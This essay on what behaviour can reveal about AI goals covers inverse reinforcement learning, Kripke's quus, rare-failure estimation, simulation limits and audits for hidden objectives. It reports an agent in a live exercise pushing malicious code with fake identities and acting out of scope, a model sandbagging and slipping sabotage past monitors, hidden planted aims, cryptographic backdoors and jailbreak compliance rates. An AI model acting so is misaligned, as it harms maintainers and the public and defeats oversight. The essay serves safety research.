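Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to infer a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that more than one reward function always fits the behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. It is more serious when two reward functions differ in a situation the observer has not seen, as in the corridor example. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can remove this second kind of ambiguity by watching the agent in enough different environments, provided the agent always does what is best according to its own reward function.

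Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns rewards into actions, including all the agent's biases and mistakes:

> p(R) = the agent's behaviour

Suppose Ann always orders tea when she could have coffee. The most obvious explanation is that she prefers tea and chooses what she prefers, but she might also prefer coffee and always choose the opposite of what she prefers, or have no preference and order tea automatically. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner (the rule that turns rewards into behaviour) could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway. So even if we knew what Ann would do in every possible situation, we couldn't rule out any reward function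 from her behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, which ruled out the photon that vanishes once it is out of reach, does not rule out the silly explanations of her behaviour. "She does these things, and wants nothing" is hardly longer than a description of what she does, and no explanation of the behaviour can be much shorter than that description. Reversing both the preference and the planner adds only two minus signs, so the explanation on which she wants the opposite is about as simple as the true one. The explanation we find reasonable, which gives her particular wants and human weaknesses, is probably longer than the silly ones. They admit that someone could invent a programming language in which it was shorter, and "grue" raises the same difficulty for every appeal to simplicity. They conclude that we must bring our own assumptions about what people want,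 or how they go wrong, because we can't get these from observing behaviour.

The result also applies to CoinRun. Perhaps the program's goal was the coin, but it could not recognise one that was not at the right-hand end. This explanation fits every run in which the program went past a coin, though it sounds like special pleading when the coin is in plain view.

All of these explanations predict the same behaviour in every circumstance, so a person who only needs to know what the program will do can ignore the difference between them. The difference matters to someone who wants to give Ann what she would like or to improve the planner. A program whose goal was the coin but which failed to recognise it would start collecting coins once its vision improved, while a program whose goal was to go right would just run right more skilfully. The theorem concerns what behaviour can establish, so we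 may still be able to learn more from the structure that produces the behaviour.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called *quus*:

> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
>
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that you have always meant quus by "plus", so you should answer 5 to be consistent. All your past sums fit his suggestion. Goodman asked which regularities we may project from past cases, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about you made it true that you meant plus.

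An obvious reply is that you were disposed to answer 125, even though nobody had asked. Kripke makes two objections. Your dispositions are finite, because some numbers are so long that you would die before you had finished reading them. What you are disposed to say therefore fits addition, but it also fits a function that departs from addition only for numbers too long for you. And your dispositions include errors. Some people regularly forget to carry when they add. If what they mean is whatever they are disposed to answer, they never make a mistake, and are correctly calculating some peculiar function of their own. (Kripke complained too that a disposition determines what you *will* say and not what you *ought* to say, and many readers take this to be his main point.)

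The main reply is that the relevant dispositions are those a person would have in ideal conditions, with unlimited time and memory and no lapses of attention. Kripke answered that we have no idea what someone with an enormously enlarged brain would say. If we stipulate that she would give the answer that follows from what she means, we have assumed what we set out to explain. Jerry Fodor, who defended the appeal to ideal conditions, pointed out that scientists trust the ideal gas laws without knowing everything that would be true if ideal gases existed. This is a fair answer to the objection about length, but it deals less well with errors, because we need some reason to count forgetting to carry as a lapse and not as part of the rule.

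C. B. Martin and John Heil suggested that people who forget to carry do have the disposition to add, but something interferes with it. Handfield and Bird argued in reply that a thing with a fink or mask inside it doesn't have the disposition.

We can settle what counts as an error in a pocket calculator by asking what its designers intended. This doesn't work for a learned system, because nobody wrote the rule it follows and we don't know whether it has the goal its developers intended. When the character in CoinRun falls into lava, we call the fall a mistake because we have already decided that the character was trying to get somewhere else. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same circularity. We can't tell which actions are mistakes until we know the goal, and we can't infer the goal until we know which actions are mistakes. In practice, people get around this by assuming that a system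 is reasonably competent at whatever it does often. That is sensible for a program after 200 million steps of training, but we can't infer much from it about how the program would behave in situations unlike its training.

### Inner states or summaries of behaviour?

Realists about goals think that when behaviour fits several goals, there is a further fact about which one the system has, because they take a goal to be a real state of the system that explains what it does. Tugby favours a version on which goals are powers, which are directed at their outcomes whether or not those outcomes ever occur. A cat's crouching, for example, can be directed at a mouse that never comes. On this view, the cat would chase a mouse because it has the goal, so the goal does not consist of facts about what the cat would do. Tugby admits that it is unclear how a power could be directed at something impossible,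 though people seem to have had impossible goals, such as squaring the circle.

Daniel Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that we can predict well by treating the system as a rational agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote his statement that any such system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Dennett did not think this made goals a fiction, because the patterns in behaviour are real. But he denied that there is always a deeper fact to settle what the pattern leaves open. One of his examples is a vending machine built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where a local coin fits it equally well. Its inner workings are the same in both places. Dennett thought it pointless to ask whether they are *really* for detecting quarters, apart from what people built and chose the machine to do.

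Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope applied a view of this kind to AI in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were answering the argument that training will probably produce a model that feigns good behaviour, because far more possible goals would lead a model to feign it than to behave well sincerely. They object that this argument treats a goal as a separate component, which training picks from a long list and inserts into the network. They call that picture *goal realism* and prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that talking about a model's goal is a way of summarising how it behaves. They add that neural networks often generalise, although the same way of counting would prove that they never do, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both.

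The objection to counting is a good one, and a realist can accept it, because we can't infer how likely training is to produce a type of goal from the number of possible goals of that type. But reductionism doesn't remove the worry behind the counting argument. The CoinRun program ran past the coin whether or not any part of it deserved to be called a goal. A reductionist can express the same worry as a claim about how a model's behaviour will generalise, and that claim will be just as hard to check.

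The experiments partly support each side. In CoinRun the actor and the critic seemed to favour different outcomes, which is a problem for anyone who expects to find one goal stored in one place. Brown and Young could describe a program's choices with a few numbers, the kind of compact and predictive pattern that Dennett had in mind. A realist may suspect that such a simple pattern has an equally simple cause inside the network, but Brown and Young fitted their numbers to behaviour and did not look for that cause.

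A realist and a reductionist can agree about whether a program has a goal even if it never meets a situation that would reveal the answer. Suppose a program would run past a coin in the middle of a level but never meets one. Both will say that it does not have the goal of getting coins, provided that the reductionist's summary of its behaviour covers what it would do as well as what it has done. The summary has to cover both, or else the cat at the silent mousehole would have no goal. They disagree about why the program would run past the coin. A realist explains this by the program's goal, while a reductionist explains it by the program's parameters and treats the goal as a name for the pattern.

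A harder case is a goal that would not show in any circumstances. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss *language agents*, programs that keep a written file of memories and aims and use a language model to act on it. In one experiment, an agent whose initial description included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party went around its simulated town inviting everyone. The agent's goal is a sentence stored in a particular place. Suppose that a fault stops the program from ever reading one line of the file, which says that the agent desires to burn down the town hall. A reductionist will say that the agent has no such desire. Most realists would agree, because they call an inner state a desire only if it helps to guide action, and this one does not, though a realist could say that the stored sentence is enough. If an engineer repaired the fault, the line would begin to affect what the agent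 did, and both sides would then agree that it had acquired a dangerous goal.

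## For a trained network, which missing observations could be made?

An engineer who wonders what the agent would do about the town hall can copy the program, repair the copy, and watch what it does in another simulated town. A trained network is a list of numbers, so an exact copy has the same dispositions, and testing the copy does nothing to the original. Nobody can do this with glasses or people. To judge the glass in the cupboard, the inspectors had to drop other glasses from its batch and assume that it was like them, and Jones had no duplicate who could be put in danger.

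### The same input gives the same output

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Another part of the program then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The program can always pick the highest-scoring token, as in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). More often it picks at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. But the random numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a number called the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same series.

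A trained network's parameters, input and seed together determine its output. Once these are specified, the claim "the model would output B on this input" is true or false before anyone runs the model, just as the product of two long numbers is definite before anyone multiplies them. Such a claim is easier to check than most claims about what a thing would do, because anyone with a copy can run the model, and running it leaves the model unchanged.

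If the claim leaves out the seed, it becomes a claim about chances, such as that the model outputs B for 3 seeds in 100. The hardware can matter too, because computers round their results. On most computers, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A system that serves many users at once may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the two texts then differ from that point on. This is a reason to specify the order of the calculation, or to claim only how often B occurs.

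### When the surroundings can't be copied

An *agent* built on a language model may search the internet, run programs, keep notes, and exchange messages with people or other agents. Everything it gets back becomes part of its next input.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a cybersecurity exercise and access to the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. To find out what the agent would have done if the maintainer had agreed, researchers could take a saved record of the run, replace the refusal with an acceptance, and let a copy of the agent continue. This would show the agent's next action. But if that action were another message or a download, the researchers would have to invent the response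 to it, and to the action after it. After twenty steps, the result would depend on the invented responses as much as on the agent.

They could not restart the whole exercise from the same point either, because nobody can put the internet, or the people on it, back to how they were before the first run. The agent had left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

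So a network's definite outputs do not make every claim about an agent definite. At each step, there is a fact about what the agent would do given a particular input and seed. But what it would have done over a whole week depends on what other people would have done, so the doubts about Jones apply here too.

### Finding the input

These complications hardly matter for a single short prompt. But people who worry about a model usually suspect that it would misbehave on some input nobody has tried, without having a particular one in mind.

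Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and that we consider only prompts of exactly 20 tokens. There are 100,000 choices for each position, so the number of prompts is

> 100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

If a billion computers had each tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵ of the possible twenty-token prompts. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but excluding those would still leave too many to test. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, there would be 10²⁰ prompts, and testing them at a million a second would take about three million years. Real prompts can be thousands of tokens long.

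Unlike the claim about the red swan, the claim that *some* input would make a model misbehave can in principle be refuted, provided the network has fixed parameters and a limit on prompt length. The number of possible inputs is then finite, and each has a definite output for each seed, so a complete search would settle the matter. Anyone could make any single observation in that search, but there are too many for anyone to make them all.

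### What a million clean trials leave open

The usual alternative is to test a random sample of inputs. If the model fails on none of them, statisticians use a simple rule, the *rule of three*, to estimate how high its failure rate might still be.

Let p be the chance of failure in each trial, and N the number of independent trials. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e⁻ᵖᴺ when p is small. We look for the value of p at which a clean record would be a 1-in-20 coincidence:

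> e⁻ᵖᴺ = 0.05, so pN ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/N

If the true rate were higher than 3/N, a clean record would be even less likely, so we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/N.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

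The true rate may be lower than this limit, and after a million clean trials it may well be zero. But the trials can't distinguish zero from one in a million, and the difference matters at the scale on which people use these models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer would give an average of one a day if it received a million queries a day.

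The rule also assumes the trials are a fair sample of real use. Suppose one real use in 10,000 has a feature that never occurs in the tests, and the model always fails when that feature is present. The model could pass any number of tests and still fail 100,000 times in a billion uses. More trials of the same kind would lower the calculated limit without making this failure less likely.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

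Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating small probabilities without billions of trials. They used three very small language models, the largest with four layers, and artificial kinds of input, such as random strings of Spanish tokens. For each kind, they chose target tokens that the model produced at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. They measured these rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once.

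One approach, *importance sampling*, draws inputs that favour the rare output more often than they would normally occur, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose that 1 input in a million produces the rare output. If researchers draw from an altered source in which those inputs are 100,000 times as common, about 1 draw in 10 will produce it, and dividing that rate by 100,000 gives the original rate. The other approach measures the network's internal values, called *activations*, on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to how often they would reach values that produce the rare output. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

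But importance sampling has to find some input that works, and there are cases where nobody can. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function that turns any text into a string of 256 binary digits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is beyond any computer. Yet it is easy to estimate the chance that a random input produces it, which is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, by treating the output as random. Here a well-supported theory of the function gives us the probability of an event without a single instance of it. (It doesn't tell us which inputs, if any, would do it.)

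They suggest using such methods on a model that might behave well only in training. Testers could define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real input some chance of coming up, and then estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They would need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model could not cause one by accident. This would cover situations that nobody had thought of, but the probabilities to be estimated could be extremely small. If only one of the 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens led to a catastrophe, the probability would be far below the one in a billion that the experiments reached.

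Testing a prompt once can also miss rare failures, because the output depends on the random seed. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the highest-scoring token. When it gave 10,000 randomised answers to each, it complied at least once with 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

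An automatic judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and with so many answers even a very accurate judge could produce misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63 per cent of the requests by mistake. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge usually makes fewer mistakes than this, though it might make more with one model's style than with another's.

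To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the slow method with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure rates of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the rate by several powers of ten, so a good estimate for one wording may be of little use for predicting the rate when someone else words the request differently.

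In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how risky the worst of many queries would be from a small number of them. They measured each query's chance of producing an unwanted response, and found that the highest chance tends to grow with the number of queries in a regular pattern. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces this response once in 10⁸ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved, and their method would predict that it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then produce the response once in 100 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 once in 10.

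When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of the misuse cases. That is impressive for something nobody had observed in the smaller sample, though a factor of ten is a wide margin. They tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they started from, and they drew the small and large sets from the same source. They did not study real queries that differ in kind from the test queries, and the rule of three does not help with those either.

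A newer method uses almost no inputs. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) fit a probability distribution to a network's activations and sample internal states from it. They keep the states in which the target token is closest to being the network's top prediction, make slightly altered copies of them, and repeat the selection with a stricter threshold. If one state in ten passes each of eight successive thresholds, the estimated probability of the target token being the top prediction is one in a hundred million.

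Parulekar and Liu tested this on Wu and Hilton's small models. For the rarest targets, the methods that search for inputs often found none and so wrongly estimated the probability as zero. The older method based on activations tended to overestimate. The new estimates were closer to the truth on the whole but more scattered. The older method still scored better when the scoring punished underestimates heavily, so someone worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it. Both methods' estimates depend on an assumption about how the activations are distributed, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of their worst underestimates to that assumption.

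All the experiments on these small models concern a single token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since the behaviour people worry about is usually a long series of actions.

### Conditions that nobody can set up

Some conditions resist testing however good the sampling is, and for different reasons.

Suppose someone multiplies two large prime numbers, publishes the product, and destroys all record of the primes. If the product is 2,048 binary digits long (about 617 decimal digits), no known method can recover the primes with existing computers. Now suppose a model would misbehave if and only if its prompt contained those two primes. A program could easily check whether two numbers were the right ones by multiplying them, but no tester could write the prompt that would trigger the misbehavior.

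The laws of nature allow this observation, since the primes are numbers that someone could type. People lack the means to find them, as they lacked the means to see the far side of the moon in 1936. A better method or computer might change that. Testers can trigger a behaviour that depends on the date by giving the model a false date, but to trigger one that depends on a factorisation they would have to find the primes. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a network can plant some behaviours in it that no efficient test would find.

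This doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. There is no obvious reason a model would learn to respond to the factors of one particular number. A more realistic worry is that it might learn to respond to evidence that is merely hard to forge, such as a detailed and consistent record of several years of future news.

Other conditions are easy to bring about but too dangerous. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky wishes that research on AI safety could be more like research on car safety, where companies can crash a car, learn fairly well what would happen in a real accident, and still have others like it. To observe directly how a model would act with real power over its overseers, researchers would have to give it that power. They might be able to do so, and they could keep an unaltered copy of the model, but they might no longer be able to use the result.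 The obstacle is the danger of making the observation, not whether anyone can describe it or carry it out. A safer test is to give the model real control over something small, such as a modest budget, but this relies on the doubtful assumption that it would treat greater power in the same way.

A third kind of condition is an internal state that no input produces. The small models in these experiments have 512 activations at their last stage. Even if each could take only 1,000 values, there would be 1,000⁵¹², or 10¹⁵³⁶, combinations. There are only 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, so prompts of that length could produce only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

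Researchers can put a copy of the network into one of the other states by setting its activations directly, so they can easily verify a claim like "if someone set the activations to these values, the model would output B." The claim may have no practical importance, though, if no input would ever put the model in that state. Showing that no input leads there is hard, because it would take either a mathematical proof or the complete search that nobody can carry out. In the primes example, by contrast, the dangerous prompt is known to exist but nobody can produce it. The states that Parulekar and Liu sample and the unsafe models that Angell and colleagues construct raise the same question of practical importance. Angell and colleagues address it by weighting each answer by its probability in the original model, so an answer that the original would hardly ever give counts for almost nothing.

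### What a simulation verifies

If the real case is too dangerous, testers can simulate it. When they test a car this way, critics can always object that real roads are different. Simulation works better for a network in one respect, because the network's next output depends only on its parameters, its input and the seed. Real power over its overseers could affect that output only through the input, so a simulation that supplied exactly the same input would show exactly what the model would do in the real case.

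In practice, simulated inputs differ from real ones. A simulated website may have no history, and simulated people may answer too quickly or agree too easily. The result then applies to the real case only if the model responds to both in the same way. It might not, because of evaluation awareness or because it relies on some detail that the simulation lacks. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes such fragile reliance from using the detail to pursue different aims in different settings, but notes that the two look the same within the test.

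A bad result therefore establishes more than a good one. If a model attacks a simulated company, at least one input leads it to do so, and the remaining question is whether anything like that input will occur in use. If it behaves well, testers have learned only about the inputs they used. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation that used more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. By the rule of three, even a perfect record on that many tasks would allow a failure rate of up to about 1 in 18,000, and that limit would apply only to similar work.

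AISI has run both simulated and live tests. In its simulated environments, each task has a defined scope, and AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside that scope or breaks an explicit rule. In the live exercise of July 2026, AISI counted the runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the internet against real people or organisations.

| Model | Live runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs |
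|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

A cheating rate from the simulated environments would not be directly comparable with these figures, even for the same model, because an agent that only broke a rule within its simulated network would count as cheating but would not add to the live figures. The numbers are also small. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate had been 10 per cent, the chance of seeing at most one such run in 35 would still have been about one in eight.

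The live runs were also not independent trials, since some agents used what an earlier one had left on the internet. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to OpenAI, the instructions for the live exercise named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. But AISI found that in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go out of scope to solve the task. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in other runs with correct instructions.

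Even the live runs may not show what a model does when it believes its situation is real, because AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that the people were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. But the live runs did show how real people responded, which the designers of a simulation would have had to guess. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. Whether an attack does any harm depends on such people as well as on the model.

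Testers would have to give the same model the same tasks many times, half the time on the live internet and half on an imitation of it, to measure the effect of the setting. That would be hard to justify after this incident, and AISI is now tightening its control of internet access in these exercises.

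## Can other evidence stand in for the behaviour nobody has seen?

If a test is too dangerous to run, or nobody can find the input that would trigger the behaviour, investigators have to rely on indirect evidence. Santos-Grueiro similarly concluded from his theorem that testers need information beyond the model's inputs and outputs to distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same result in every behavioural test.

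Other evidence bears on behaviour nobody has seen only through an assumption that links the two, and the lesson of Church's proof was that this assumption needs independent support.

| Evidence | Linking assumption | How to test the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| activity inside the model | a pattern that goes with an aim in models we understand goes with the same aim in this one | plant an aim in a model and see whether people who don't know it can find it |
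| training history | models with similar training act alike in situations the training left out | predict a new model's behaviour from its training, then watch it |
| the model's own reports | what a model says about itself depends on its own dispositions | see whether it predicts itself better than an outsider does |
| behaviour in related cases | the unseen case resembles the observed ones in whatever affects the behaviour | predict some known cases from others |

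### An aim that somebody planted

To test whether auditors can discover a model's hidden aim, researchers need a model whose hidden aim they already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic made one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model with the help of a *reward model*, a program that scores its answers in place of a human judge. The researchers invented 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on documents that presented the quirks as fact, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which was good evidence that it aimed to get high scores from reward models and had not just learned 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

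Four teams then examined the model without knowing what the researchers had done. Three had its parameters and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, got the model to write the user's side of a conversation, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activations into simpler patterns that people can often interpret. Because these teams had both the parameters and the data, their success does not show how much studying the activations helped. One team's failure is also weak evidence about what auditors can generally learn from conversation alone.

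People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as a covert preference for Russia's interests, or uncritical praise only for Anthropic's researchers. Using four methods for each behaviour, they made 56 models, all trained not to disclose their planted behaviour. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

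| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| conversation, and a tool that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| conversation, and a tool that shifts the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that only sent it text. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more effectively not to confess, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. The honesty tool often made models report faults they did not have, and the investigator then wasted effort on those.

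In another case, a sparse autoencoder picked up patterns related to programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests. The investigator asked the model some general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. It had the internal evidence but still needed to think of the right hypothesis. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a better one might have learned more from the same evidence.

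### From planted aims to unplanned ones

These audits test the first linking assumption independently, because the investigators did not know the answers. A method tried only after the answer is known deserves less trust. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team had to work out which of ten models were *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below their ability. Researchers tried several promising methods only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, and the paper warns that the results are not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

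Auditors who can find planted aims, even in a blind test, may still miss unplanned ones. Researchers plant an aim through a short period of extra training devoted to it, which changes a small and recognisable part of what the network represents. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than a model whose aim emerged more diffusely. The method of planting clearly matters, since average success across all the tools ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours in every group. Auditors may also not think of a description that fits an unplanned aim, especially if a goal is only a pattern in behaviour and not a distinct inner state.

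We can calculate how reassuring a clean audit should be. Let d be the chance that the audit finds a hidden aim if there is one, and f the chance that it reports one if there is none.

> odds of a hidden aim after a clean audit = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose we think, before an audit, that a model is 10 per cent likely to have a hidden aim. If the audit detects 58 per cent of such aims and never gives a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability to about 4.5 per cent. If it detects only 22 per cent, again with no false alarms, the probability falls only to about 8 per cent. If it detects 58 per cent but also wrongly flags 30 per cent of models without a hidden aim, the probability falls to 6.25 per cent.

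Nobody knows d for an unplanned aim. AuditBench does not measure f either, because the investigator has to make ten guesses in every run and can't report that there is nothing to find. Success on planted aims still gives us some reason to think that d is above f for unplanned aims too. That is enough to make a clean audit some evidence against an unplanned aim, but we don't know how strong that evidence is.

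### What the model writes while it reasons

Many current models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, which anyone can read without special tools. Using it as evidence about unseen behaviour assumes that the text reflects the computation that determines what the model does. Researchers have tested this assumption by planting hints in prompts. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their chains of thought.

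OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past OpenAI's internal monitors. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

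OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The findings are therefore stronger evidence that Astra can hide than that it is inclined to. But this ability makes a clean chain of thought weaker evidence that Astra has no hidden aim. Clean reasoning is evidence of that only if a model with a hidden aim would probably have revealed it, and Astra is less likely to do so than Sol. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

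### What training history can show

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, state the assumption about training history most boldly: "You do get what you train for." The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and were answering people who compare training to evolution. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which records nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think this makes a model's values much more predictable. In their example, a person who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

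Direct control of every parameter guarantees less than this. The programmers in the CoinRun experiment also had that control, but their program still learned to run right, which worked just as well in its training levels as fetching the coin. The person in the example has seen people condemn money-lending many times, so hers is not an unseen case of the relevant kind.

Training history is more useful once somebody has checked what similar training did to other models, as Brown and Young did in their mazes. Without such a check, it can mislead. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure computer code without telling the user, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The same code did not have this effect when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class. These results can help predict how the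 next model will behave, but they would have been hard to predict by reading the code.

Sometimes the training data reveal almost nothing. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a known method to train a model that answers harmful requests written in cipher and otherwise behaves normally. Part of the training data is harmless and the rest is encrypted, so an inspector could read every example without noticing anything wrong.

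### Asking the model

A developer could also ask a model what it would do. A correct answer would not show self-knowledge, since a description of AI assistants in general might have been just as accurate. A good experiment therefore has to compare the model's predictions about itself with an outsider's predictions about it.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used simple questions to test whether models could predict their own behaviour. The researchers might ask a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it were asked to continue a list of animals. They could then give it the list and check. At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. After training on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, they did better on kinds of task that the training had not included. The researchers also trained a second model on the same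 number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model whose behaviour is in question | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model had the advantage when predicting itself, so general ability can't explain the results. More examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2 per cent. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

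*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in how they learn, which could give each an advantage in predicting its own behaviour without any introspection. The larger problem here is that the models failed on any question that depended on a long response, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer if someone asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

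The researchers suggest that the model may work out its answer internally and then read off the second letter. If so, it succeeds in a case where a tester could run the model and observe the answer directly. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this option of running the model. Models mostly fail to say what they would have decided if the facts had been different, so the paper's remedy is to let the model put the question to a copy of itself that has those other facts.

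Betley and colleagues also tested general tendencies in a 2025 experiment. They trained some models to make risky choices about money and others to make cautious ones, using examples that contained no words for either attitude. The first group then described themselves as bold and the second as careful. A model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure. But Shenoy and colleagues describe this ability as unreliable in models not trained to describe themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an earlier test that resembles the CoinRun problem. When two decision rules fitted a scenario equally well, models were only marginally better than chance at predicting which rule they would follow.

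Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made the widest comparison so far in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often twelve models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, lying, or breaking a company's policy in different situations, then tried several ways of predicting how the rates varied. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the behaviour, and 0 would mean that they had no such relation to it.

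| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| the model's report about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| its report about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| its answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| other models' reports about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| how other models behaved in the same test | 0.53 |

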